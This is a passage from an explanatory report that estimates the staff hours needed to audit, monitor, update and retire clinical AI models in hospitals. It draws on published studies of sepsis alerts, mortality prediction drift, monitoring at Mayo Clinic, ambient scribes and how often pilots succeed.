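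The number of misses depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases with the definition most common in clinical research, 3,881 with one designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 with one based on a US measure of hospital quality. The definitions differed most for the 135,163 emergency patients who went home without being admitted, of whom 374 had sepsis by the research definition and six by the surveillance definition. A hospital checking whether its alert overlooks patients who are then sent home could therefore get very different answers depending on the definition it uses.

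Such a search also misses sepsis that nobody suspected. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed the infection, the patient is recorded as not having sepsis, so the search is least able to find the most serious missed cases.

Exclusions can also hide missed cases. The Michigan figures leave out patients whose sepsis began in the first hour, who make up 30.1% of all Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. This would be harsh on the model, since doctors had already begun to suspect infection in these patients, but the lower figure matters to a hospital that expects the alert to cover everyone.

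A team could also save time by reading only the charts where a miss is likely, such as those of patients who died. In the four months that Wong and colleagues studied, 187 patients died in hospital at Michigan, and 97 of them had sepsis, though the model had probably flagged some of those 97. Reading all 187 charts would take 31 hours. But 93% of Michigan's sepsis patients survived their stay, and a team that reviewed only deaths would overlook every miss among those survivors. The team could instead read charts with scores just below the alert threshold, but it would then overlook patients whose scores were far too low.

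Incident reports take the least time, because they rely on staff who happen to notice a problem. The emergency doctor at Duke who remembered two intensive care patients for whom there had been no Sepsis Watch call could have filed a report for each. Such reports help find causes, but they can't be used to estimate how often misses happen, and their number may rise only because staff have become more alert to the problem. A hospital with little time could use a computer search to estimate the miss rate, a review of deaths to find cases worth studying, and a small random sample to see what kinds of cases the search fails to count.

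### The hours behind the Stanford audit

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, unusually recorded how long their search took. They audited Epic's End-of-Life Index and Stanford's own model, which both estimate the risk of dying within a year and are used to pick out patients for a conversation about their wishes for future care. The team tested the Epic model in primary care, on cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, and the Stanford model in the two hospital settings.

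The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. They counted each "no" as a case the model should have flagged. In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians answered, for up to five recent patients each, and in hospital medicine 18 of 22 did. The researchers gave these clinicians chocolates as an incentive. On the cancer wards, two oncologists from the research team answered for all the patients in their care.

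In hospital medicine, the Epic model flagged 34 of 305 patients, and clinicians agreed about 26 of them, a PPV of 76%. But clinicians had identified 133 patients in all, so the model's sensitivity was only 20%. Someone who reviewed only the flagged patients would have seen no sign of the 107 it missed. The model's sensitivity was 27% on the cancer wards and 37% in primary care, where the team used a lower threshold. The Stanford model's sensitivity was much higher, at 69% in hospital medicine and 89% on the cancer wards, but it flagged 38% and 75% of patients, compared with 11% and 21% for the Epic model.

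These results measure agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong. In earlier studies, the surprise question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die. The clinicians could also see the Stanford model's flag when they answered, which may have improved the model's results.

Scientific American reported 115 hours for this audit, which is the average for one setting. The three settings together took 344 hours, unless some work counted towards more than one. The table shows the estimated hours for each task.

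| Task | Primary care | Cancer wards | Hospital medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the sample size | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Extracting predictions, ethics approval | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking clinicians for answers | 25 | none | 22 |
| Organising the chocolates | 26 | none | 22 |
| Clinicians' time answering | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Recording the answers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Processing and analysing data | 41 | 58 | 44 |
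| Presenting results, surveying decision makers | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Total as reported | 145 | 88 | 111 |

The audit counts the clinicians' time, estimating one or two minutes per answer. (The tasks for hospital medicine add up to 118 hours, so the reported total for that setting may have left out the clinicians' seven hours.) Judging the patients took about 21 hours across the three settings. Persuading clinicians to judge them took 95 hours, including 48 for the chocolates, and data analysis took 143. An estimate based only on the time needed to judge each case would have missed more than 90% of the work.

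Lu and colleagues expect a repeat to take about 75 hours per setting, because they spent 40 of the 115 hours writing and revising code and presentations. They also think a team with established procedures could finish in a few weeks instead of eight to ten months.

A hospital should not apply the Stanford figures to a rare condition. The team expected 20% to 70% of patients to be at risk, so it calculated that it needed only 19 to 176 patients per setting to check whether the models predicted the right number of deaths. With Michigan's base rate for sepsis, the same calculation gives about 1,000 patients. Clinicians could also answer the surprise question in a minute or two for patients they knew, while someone checking for missed sepsis has to read the chart. The Stanford hours cover only measuring how often the models missed patients, because the team did not investigate why each one was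 missed.

### Drift and late outcomes

An audit describes a system at one point in time, so it cannot show later drift. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

How soon staff could learn about a missed case depended on the task. They usually knew within one to three days whether a patient on a ward had deteriorated enough to need intensive care. Confirming sepsis took three to 14 days, and confirming a diagnosis in an outpatient clinic took two to eight weeks. A monthly check of the outpatient system would therefore mostly describe how it had performed a month or two earlier, and the system would have kept making the same errors in the meantime.

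All four systems became less accurate. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the events happen, changed earliest and most consistently. The sepsis model's calibration slope, which should be close to 1, fell from 0.99 before deployment to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. Its C-statistic hardly changed at first, from 0.80 to 0.79, and later fell to 0.75. Missing and late input data were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in the patient population were. Staff can see missing and late data as soon as the model runs, without waiting for outcomes.

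Kopanitsa studied only what happened to systems that nobody had retrained or adjusted. The study covers only four anonymous systems and reports their calibration and C-statistics, but not how many cases they missed.

Late outcomes can also mislead, because doctors act on the system's warnings. Suppose an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never needs intensive care. In the records, that alert looks like a false positive. Patients the system missed still end up in intensive care, so its measured sensitivity falls even though it is working. Kopanitsa calls this label feedback. It affects data on missing inputs less, but those data don't measure whether patients benefit.

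Performance declined less in other systems. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found no drift over a year in a hospital's tool for deciding which patients need blood cultures, even though that year fell during the covid-19 pandemic and the tool's training data contained no covid-19 patients. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in their sepsis model over about five months. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which of more than five million veterans will die or go into hospital within 90 days. They found no significant drift before the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2020, the model's sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 48.0%, which could be due to chance. If the change was real, the model missed about 3,500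 more veterans. The researchers could measure the change from records of deaths and admissions, without reading charts.

Scientific American reported a drop of 7 percentage points for the University of Pennsylvania's algorithm for cancer patients. The original study, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), suggests that this was the drop in the share of visits that the algorithm flagged, from 35.0% before the pandemic to 28.2% in June to December 2020. The algorithm's sensitivity fell by more than twice as much, from 58.8% to 42.3%.

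Parikh and colleagues do not count the missed prompts, but Parikh later told a reporter that there were hundreds. At its earlier rate, the algorithm would have flagged about 4,600 more visits in those seven months. Many patients had several visits and not all of them died, so hundreds of missed conversations are plausible.

The algorithm predicts death within 180 days, so nobody could have fully measured its sensitivity for June visits until December. The fall in the share of flagged visits was visible much sooner and was a reason to investigate, though healthier patients could also have explained it. The C-statistic and calibration would have given little warning. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that neither declined markedly. A hospital that relied on calibration alone would have caught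 the problem in Kopanitsa's systems, which lost calibration early, but missed the one at Penn. Missing data contributed to both problems.

### Investigating one miss

Imagine a cancer patient at Penn who had a video visit in the summer of 2020 and died four months later. The algorithm had not prompted the doctor to discuss the patient's wishes. (The patient is invented, but the figures below come from the studies.)

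An investigator would first confirm that the algorithm missed this case. The patient died within 180 days, so the investigator would only need to check whether the algorithm scored the visit and put the risk below 10%, the threshold for a prompt. If the score was higher, the prompt may not have reached the doctor, or the doctor may have ignored it, and the investigator would need to examine the software or the clinic's routine instead of the model. Confirmation takes longer for a condition like sepsis, where whether a case counts as a miss can depend on the definition used.

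The investigator next has to find out what information the algorithm had at the time, which is possible only if the hospital has kept the old scores and inputs. At Stanford, the Epic model produced new scores every day, but the researchers could not retrieve past ones and had to rely on a single day's scores for each setting. At Penn, the investigator might find that the patient had no recent laboratory tests. The algorithm gave visits without earlier tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for visits with them. It may have rated the patient low-risk mainly because the record contained so little.

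The investigator then has to decide whether the case is isolated. One miss doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a model with a sensitivity of 60% misses four cases in ten when it works as expected. A search of the records can show whether other patients have the same problem. At Penn, the share of visits without earlier tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and video and phone visits went from almost none to 26.4%. The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate hardly changed. This suggests that missing tests were a cause, though Parikh and colleagues note that changes they couldn't measure, such as how advanced the cancers were, may also have contributed.

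A likely cause can also turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs to the veterans' model had changed noticeably, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift.

If the problem affects other patients, the investigator has to report it to the people who run the system, to the vendor if there is one, and to the doctors who rely on it. Doctors need to know which patients the algorithm currently misses so that they can consider them themselves. Kopanitsa argues that responsibility can't rest with the developers alone when the cause lies in documentation or data systems, and that clinical, technical and quality staff should share it. This is sensible, but it means even a simple problem can take up time in several departments.

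Possible corrections include repairing the flow of data, changing the threshold, recalibrating or retraining the model, and suspending it. Lowering the threshold would have done little for the Penn patient, because a threshold low enough to catch a risk of 1.5% would also have flagged many people who were not dying. Parikh and colleagues recommend considering retraining. But the scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020, probably as patients resumed their usual care, so a model retrained on data from the summer might soon have needed retraining again. A warning on records without recent tests might have been quicker. After any of these changes, the hospital would have had to wait another 180 days to check against deaths whether the correction had worked.

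None of these studies records how many hours or staff it takes to investigate a miss. Kopanitsa sets out the stages from the first warning to reassessment and says that the data for judging whether a change is serious arrive within days or weeks, but does not give the staff time for any stage. A hospital therefore has to make its own estimate. The sample of 3,012 charts at Michigan would turn up about 60 misses. If each took three hours to investigate (again an invented figure), the investigations would add 180 hours to the 500 spent finding the misses. The hospital could reduce the added time by confirming all 60, sorting them by likely cause and fully tracing only a few from each group. Timing the first ten investigations would give it better data on staff time than any of these studies provide.

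## Estimating the work of monitoring, updating and retiring a system

Monitoring and updating an AI system continues for as long as the system runs. Several hospitals have described who does this work and how often, but few have recorded the hours. An estimate therefore has to combine a handful of measured figures with assumptions.

### Dashboards and scheduled checks

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of this work. It describes how a team in the radiology department at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, looks after 17 algorithms that Mayo built itself. Twelve outline organs or other structures on scans, and five process images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week.

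Every day, software monitors the algorithms and emails IT staff when a run fails or uses too much memory. When radiologists or imaging specialists notice a wrong result, they file a ticket, and IT staff look for the cause. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scans or patients have changed. Once a year, as a steering committee requires, the team asks users for feedback and reviews each algorithm in depth.

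Before this monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed their reports. The team has since used the weekly counts to find two algorithms that had stopped running. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped because the label on a type of MRI scan had changed and the software no longer recognised the scans it was supposed to process. The team had to rewrite the rules that select those scans. The other, which helps plan prostate radiotherapy, stopped after a change to the hospital's computer systems. The team retired it because another model could already do the same job. Accuracy statistics would not have revealed either fault, because an algorithm that doesn't run produces no results to check.

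Some faults take much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain kept failing on some scans, and specialists had to draw those outlines from scratch. The median turnaround for these scans was 44 minutes, compared with 19 when specialists had an AI outline to correct. Each ticket looked like a separate problem until the 2024 annual review showed that the failures came from very large images with thin slices, which a new type of CT scanner often produced. The algorithm often ran for over an hour on such an image before failing, longer than a specialist needed to draw the outline by hand. The team stopped sending these images to the algorithm while it developed a new model, which removed the wait, but specialists still had to outline the images by hand.

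Cook and colleagues do not report how many hours the monitoring takes, but their figures show that much of it depends on the number of algorithms rather than the number of runs. One algorithm, which measures body composition, accounts for 8,158 runs a week, or 78% of the total. Three others each run three or four times a week, yet they need the same weekly check and annual review. The reviews can also create new work. Users of a tool that aligns PET scans with other images called it a huge timesaver and asked for it to handle more radioactive tracers, and that request became a development project.

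### Testing again after an update

Hospitals also have to check a system when something around it changes. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) advises laboratories to assess every change of scanner, stain, workflow, software or model, and to revalidate the system where necessary before switching it back on. Someone has to approve each update, record the version and plan how to restore the previous one.

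The hospital controls only part of this workload because vendors decide when to release new versions. Public records are of limited help because they do not fully link software versions to problems reported after a product goes on sale (*From model failure to system harm*, 2026). One change can also affect many systems. Fourteen of Mayo's 17 algorithms can use CT scans, so a new CT scanner could mean up to 14 assessments.

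Retraining a model on recent data adds work, and some hospitals may plan to do it more often than they need to. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated five years of a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Without updates, the model's C-statistic fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its calibration error almost quadrupled. Weekly retraining prevented most of the decline in the C-statistic and kept calibration error low, and monthly retraining was not significantly worse. If checking each new version took two hours (an invented figure), checking would take 24 hours a year with monthly retraining and 104 with weekly retraining.

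Some models may need no retraining for a long time. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (2024) found no measurable decline over ten months in a model that predicts how long operations will last, despite the yearly turnover of hospital staff during that period. But ten months is short. In the children's study, the patients changed only modestly in the early years, before a larger shift began in January 2022. A hospital could reasonably skip routine retraining of a stable model, but it would still have to keep checking whether it was stable.

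### Templates, protocols and training

A hospital's own changes can also cause problems. UW Health, in Wisconsin, began using an ambient scribe with 20 clinicians in June 2024, before a larger trial of the software. In *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35% after staff simplified the template for visit notes. The old template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician entered during the visit, as a reminder to document each one, and the new template left out the list. Some notes no longer mentioned a diagnosis the clinician had recorded for the visit, which gives insurers a reason to refuse payment. Other notes described conditions that were missing from the visit's diagnosis list, or had less specific codes than before.

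Staff found the problem by reviewing 797 visits by hand. After they put the list back into the template and retrained the clinicians, accuracy returned to 80%. The scribe had not become worse, so a test of the software alone would have missed the cause.

Cheaper monitoring did not clearly detect the problem. UW Health also had a dashboard that tracked how much clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours, but not whether the codes were right. In the four weeks around the template change, time spent on notes rose by about 25 minutes per eight-hour day, but this could have been due to chance, as could the changes in the other two measures. UW Health reviewed the data weekly, mainly to find clinicians who rarely used the scribe.

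Professional coders spent 598 hours reviewing the notes by hand. If all of that work was done in the 15 weeks before the trial, it took about 40 hours a week, or one full-time coder for 20 clinicians. The trial was going to include 66 clinicians, so reviewing their notes at the same rate would have required more than three coders. The team therefore built a checker based on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Its overall documentation scores correlated closely with the coders' scores (0.97), but it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes that they had found. It is probably accurate enough to detect a drop from 79% to 35%, but not to judge whether an individual note is correct. The checker itself also needs upkeep.

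Training recurs because staff leave and new ones arrive. Among the nine studies that Donovan and colleagues reviewed, one hospital ran a permanent help desk with a technician and two clinical pharmacists, and another employed a full-time coordinator for its sepsis program. At a children's cancer hospital in Guatemala, nurses learned a warning system in a 30-minute workshop, but retraining exercises brought the total to six hours. These tasks don't depend much on how the software works, so they are a reasonable guide for AI systems too. One of the studies mentioned the central IT staff who maintained the software but left out their cost.

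### Licences, support and servers

Support after a launch can be light. On 15 January 2025, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an ambient scribe on the same day. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten people ran the launch: the chief medical information officer, a project manager, two analysts, three support staff, a trainer, a data developer and a trainee in clinical informatics. The team's job was to introduce the scribe, and the existing help desk handled requests, so a hospital should not use this launch as a reason to budget for ten permanent posts.

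By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe, and the help desk had received 34 requests about it. Twelve webinars and three sessions on customising notes drew only 25 people in total. Staff at the support booths had so little to do that they went round the clinics instead. Nobody reported a safety problem. These figures are good evidence that the software was easy to start using, but little evidence of the quality of the notes, which the team did not measure. Some clinicians stopped using the scribe because they found that editing the drafts took too long.

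Vanderbilt also bought a licence for everyone, so staff did not have to decide who should have access or track each user's cost. At UW Health, where each licence belonged to one clinician, the team set a minimum level of use for the scribe, 48% of eligible notes, and contacted clinicians who fell below it. Individual licences can cost less to buy, but they take staff time to manage.

A hospital that hosts its own model needs servers and people to run them. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of developing a language model in-house at more than $100,000 a year for each employee and more than $200,000 for a server, compared with $10,000 to $100,000 a year for a vendor's product. These figures are general price levels, not a hospital's recorded spending. *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models*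 (2024) estimates that a medium-sized healthcare organisation would spend $2 million to $5 million a year on staff to develop, deploy and maintain such models. At $100,000 each, that budget would pay for 20 to 50 people, far more than Vanderbilt needed to launch a finished product.

Hardware can be much cheaper when a hospital runs a small existing model. *Intelligent documentation in medical education* (2026) estimates that a server with one graphics processor costs $0.35 an hour, or about $3,100 a year if it runs continuously. Only about $500 of that covers maintenance, space and administration, enough to pay an employee earning $100,000 a year for little more than one day. For a small model, staff could therefore easily cost more than the equipment.

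Usage fees grow with every document a system processes. Burns and colleagues calculated that the University of Michigan would pay between $115,000 and $4.6 million a year in fees, depending on the version, if it replaced its own billing models with a commercial language model. Those fees would not cover any oversight work.

### A chatbot from launch to shutdown

A hospital in Southeast Asia with about 2,000 beds ran a chatbot for a little over 14 months. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs its history from 16 interviews and the minutes of 19 meetings. Staff used the chatbot on their phones to look up rosters, drug information, laboratory tests and guidelines. During a pilot in the emergency department, finding roster information took five to ten seconds instead of two to three minutes.

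The hospital-wide version started on 11 December 2023. Management bought 1,000 licences for a staff of 6,000 and paid for hosting on a secure government-approved cloud. The chatbot also needed current documents, so each department had to name someone to find, upload and update them. These people did this on top of their usual work and got no obvious benefit from it. After the launch, the agency that managed the hospital's IT began requiring approval for every upload. Each update needed a form, the agency could not keep up with the requests, and the information went out of date.

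Managing licences also took effort, though here the effort increased use. The project team had first given licences to senior doctors, many of whom could already find the information on their office computers. It took back unused licences and gave them to junior doctors and nurses, who moved around the hospital all day. It also ran workshops and put up posters. After these changes, activations and queries rose fourfold.

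Then, around July 2024, the hospital replaced its roster system. The new roster app could not connect to the chatbot, and data rules would have prevented the connection anyway. Rosters were what people looked up most, so many users switched to the new app. The pharmacy had meanwhile converted its data from spreadsheets to PDF files, which the chatbot could attach to its replies but not use to answer questions. Some departments began sharing documents through another mobile app.

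At the end of the first year, the project team compared the chatbot's low use with the cost of licences, hosting and user support, and recommended closing it. The hospital shut it down on 28 February 2025 and moved its users to other systems. Meetings to review the project and settle the exit continued afterwards, and the minutes that Yeow and colleagues collected run until September.

The study does not report staff hours for any of this work, including the shutdown. Donovan and colleagues call for better methods of counting the cost of withdrawing software. More upkeep would probably have kept the documents current, but extra work by the project team could not have repaired the roster connection. Closing the chatbot may well have been right, since other systems already did much of its job. A buyer could have foreseen part of the problem by asking which of the hospital's systems were due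 for replacement during the contract.

### Why the work is often left undone

Many hospitals do much less upkeep than Mayo. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models can become less accurate, but none described a well-funded, structured programme for maintaining them. One had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

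When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the work, people often named someone else. A computer scientist said that monitoring was not a researcher's job, but that hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch the errors with taking every football player off the field except the goalkeeper. The researchers call this a responsibility vacuum, in which many professions help to introduce a system but none is responsible for its upkeep.

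They also argue that hospitals have reasons not to monitor their AI systems. Launching new tools brings recognition, and interviewees described a fear of being "left behind". A hospital that doesn't monitor its systems may also escape liability for harm it never knew about. The quoted interviews give more direct evidence for the fear of falling behind than for the point about liability, which draws heavily on earlier sociological research.

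Organisations may also neglect upkeep for practical reasons rather than to avoid the truth. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) points out that upkeep competes with a constant stream of new projects for the same people's time. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten of the participants were not monitoring their AI because many of their projects were still in early testing. Organisations also lose knowledge when people leave. Owens and colleagues heard from an informatics specialist whose group trained junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs.

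Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Owens and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, university websites and recommendations, and all the participants did some academic research. They may also have been reluctant to discuss failures at their own institutions. Mayo and UW Health do organise upkeep, but both are large institutions with research staff. Smaller hospitals may need to share a monitoring service like the one that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) tested at two NHS trusts. For anyone budgeting for upkeep, the interviews are most useful as a warning that the work is unlikely to get done unless a named person has agreed to do it. One interviewee suggested following US hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director responsible for checking their tests.

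### A staffing estimate for 20 models

Suppose a hospital runs 20 AI models. One is an ambient scribe that has 1,200 users and produces 100,000 notes a year. The other 19 together run about half a million times a year, close to Mayo's volume. The table separates work that grows with the number of models from work that grows with use.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Grows with the number of models** | | |
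| Weekly check of runs and failures | 15 minutes per model | 260 |
| Annual audit | 75 hours per model | 1,500 |
| Revalidation after updates and equipment changes | two per model, 20 hours each | 800 |
| Changes to protocols, templates and training materials | 12 hours per model | 240 |
| Retirement | one model a year, 60 hours | 60 |
| **Grows with use** | | |
| Help requests about the scribe | 136 requests, one hour each | 136 |
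| Tickets about failed or wrong results | one per 1,000 runs, 30 minutes each | 250 |
| Quality checks of scribe notes | 5,000 notes, five minutes each | 417 |
| Yearly refresher training | 1,200 users, 15 minutes each | 300 |
| **Changes little with either** | | |
| Maintaining dashboards and alerts | four hours a week | 208 |
| Oversight committee | eight members, one hour a month | 96 |
| **Total** | | **4,267** |

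If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, this is about 2.4 full-time posts. At $100,000 each, the labour is worth about $237,000 a year, and more if clinicians do much of the work.

Only a few of these figures are based on evidence. The 75 hours is Lu and colleagues' estimate for repeating their Stanford audit. The number of help requests is scaled up to a year from Vanderbilt's first three months, and may be too high because users may need less help once they are familiar with the scribe. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) suggests that clinicians compare about one note in 20 with a brief version they have written themselves. The remaining frequencies and times are invented, and a hospital should replace them with its own.

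The staffing estimate depends most on how long the annual audit takes. The hospital would need 2.8 posts if the audit took 115 hours per model, as the first Stanford audit did on average, and about 1.8 if a simpler review took 20 hours. The audit includes a search for missed cases, so a hospital that has already budgeted for such a search should not count those hours twice.

Doubling the number of models without increasing total use would add 2,860 hours, or 67%, while doubling use without adding models would add 1,103 hours, or 26%. A hospital that buys many rarely used tools may therefore need more hours of upkeep than one that uses a few tools heavily.

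A heavily used scribe could reverse this. Vanderbilt has about 3.2 million patient visits a year, and by the end of March 2025 its clinicians were using the scribe for a fifth of their notes. Checking one in 20 of those notes would take about 2,700 hours a year, almost as much as all the per-model work in the table. If the hospital only wants to know the overall error rate, it can check a fixed number of notes instead, because the sample it needs hardly grows with the total number of notes. Checking a fixed share makes more sense if the aim is to keep each clinician aware of what the scribe leaves out.

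The total also doesn't show how much the hospital would depend on individual staff. If two or three people maintain 20 models and one resigns, the hospital could lose most of what it knows about several of them. Written records and a trained deputy for each model would reduce that risk but add hours the table does not include.

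## How many models reach use, and what the rest add to the cost

The staffing estimate for 20 models covers only systems that the hospital put into use. Its staff have probably also tested systems that the hospital then rejected, and that time belongs in the cost of the ones it kept. How much it adds depends on the share of candidates that reach use. In the figures behind the common claim that most AI never gets deployed, this share ranges from close to zero to about four in five, depending on whether they cover published models, cleared medical devices, pilots or whole organisations.

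### Published models and cleared devices

The best counts of published models come from intensive care, where two related reviews graded studies on a nine-level scale adapted from NASA's. At levels 3 and 4, researchers are still building the model. At level 5 they test it in new settings, and at level 6 they run a silent trial. At levels 7 and 8 staff try it in their work, and at level 9 it is part of routine care.

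Van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues (2021), in *Moving from bytes to bedside*, graded 494 studies published up to July 2020. They placed 89% at level 4 or below, 18 studies (3.6%) above level 5, and none at level 9. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, continued the search to June 2024 and found another 1,263 studies. The share at level 4 or below had fallen to 74%, mainly because more researchers had tested their models on outside data, but only 25 studies (2%) were above level 5 and none had reached level 9.

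Later reviews had similar findings. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 systematic reviews and found no evidence of routine, regulated use in any of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (2026), a review of models that predict deaths around birth, placed all 46 of its studies at levels 3 to 5.

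The 2% is a share of studies, and Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models across studies. A hospital has little reason to publish a paper when a model becomes routine, so level 9 could look empty even if many models were in use. The reviewers also excluded models intended for use beyond intensive care, which would rule out a hospital-wide sepsis alert. And 46% of the studies that developed a model used MIMIC, a research database of past intensive care patients. Many of these were probably research exercises that no hospital had planned to adopt. The 2% is good evidence that academic models rarely reach a published clinical test, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that a hospital will end up using a model it has chosen to try.

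The few models that came close to patients were also built for different tasks. About a third of the studies at level 5 or below tried to predict which patients would die, but none of the 25 more advanced studies did. Thirteen of those 25 analysed images or video.

Berkhout and colleagues cite an earlier review of AI products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after launch and fewer than 2% came with detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy. Approval allows a company to sell a product, but the available figures don't show how many hospitals have bought one.

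Most hospitals can use AI even if most published models go unused, because one product can spread to hundreds of sites. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used AI. Use of generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes, rose from 32% to 77% of hospitals in a year.

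### The 95% claim and other company surveys

In August 2025, a report from NANDA, an initiative at the MIT Media Lab, became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the researchers had found.

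Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the number to a chart about "task-specific" generative AI tools. The chart doesn't give the sample sizes or explain how its groups relate. It also shows that 40% successfully implemented general-purpose language models, a result that got much less attention.

The definition of success is just as unclear. *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey by the investment firm Wing VC, points out that the NANDA report uses the same 5% for the share of custom tools that reach production, the share of organisations that get any return, and the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool can be in production without earning anything, and a company can get a return far below a million dollars. The survey question in the NANDA report's appendix asked how many pilots a company had launched since January 2024 and how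 many it had deployed at scale, so the answers could not show what the pilots earned.

BigDATAwire reports that the researchers counted a pilot without sustained profit gains as a failure even if it had brought some benefit. It also cites the report's finding that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal projects 33%. Any mixture of the two would give a rate between 33% and 67%, so the 5% figure must rest on a much stricter definition or a different set of projects. It should not be used as the share of pilots that reach use.

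The report may still be right that profits are hard to find. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

Surveys that measure production rather than profit give higher success rates. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production, so at most 54% got there. It also found that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives had risen from 17% to 42%. According to the website State of AI, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people in August and September 2025 and found that 25% of organisations had at least 40% of their pilots in production. BriefGlance's *AI Scaling Stalled by Production Gap, Deloitte Survey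 Finds* reports that 54% expected to reach that level within six months.

McKinsey's figures don't count pilots, but 44% of respondents in 2026 said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38%. The most optimistic result comes from the software vendor Jitterbit, which found that only 2.5% of organisations reported project failure or a negative return. It surveyed companies that had already begun using AI, so those that gave up earlier would not appear.

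A success rate somewhat below one half is a reasonable starting assumption for an ordinary company pilot. The organisation's own record is better, if anyone has kept a list of the pilots that ended.

### What failed candidates add to the cost

The time spent on validation for each system that reaches use is:

hours per working system = hours to validate one candidate ÷ share of candidates that reach use

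If validating each candidate model takes 300 hours and one in ten reaches use, then each model in use requires 3,000 hours of validation, including 2,700 spent on the nine that were not used. The 300 hours is an assumption, though the Stanford audit of two models took a similar 344 hours across three settings.

| Share that reaches use | Hours per working system | Hours spent on failed candidates |
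|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| 1 in 4 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 1 in 2 | 600 | 300 |
| 10 in 11 | 330 | 30 |

The last row comes from UW Health. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how a committee there oversaw ten deployments and stopped one system before it reached patients because it performed poorly. These figures make the success rate look somewhat better than it was, because some of the ten were new versions of systems already in use. The account also comes from people who worked in the programme, and its count may leave out ideas the committee rejected early.

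Turning ideas away early reduces the cost. At UW Health, the person who wants a system first answers some basic questions about it. If the committee thinks the system is promising, it then appoints a group of clinicians, data scientists and other specialists to examine it in detail. Suppose ten candidates each get a 20-hour first look, five go on to an 80-hour test on past patients, two go on to a 200-hour silent trial, and one reaches use. The total is 1,000 hours, compared with 3,000 if all ten went through every stage, and the system that reaches use has still had its full 300 hours of validation.

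If the hospital with 20 models replaces one each year, the ten candidates, including those that fail, would take 3,000 hours a year with full validation. That adds 1.7 full-time posts to the 2.4 needed for upkeep. With staged testing, the addition is just under 0.6 posts.

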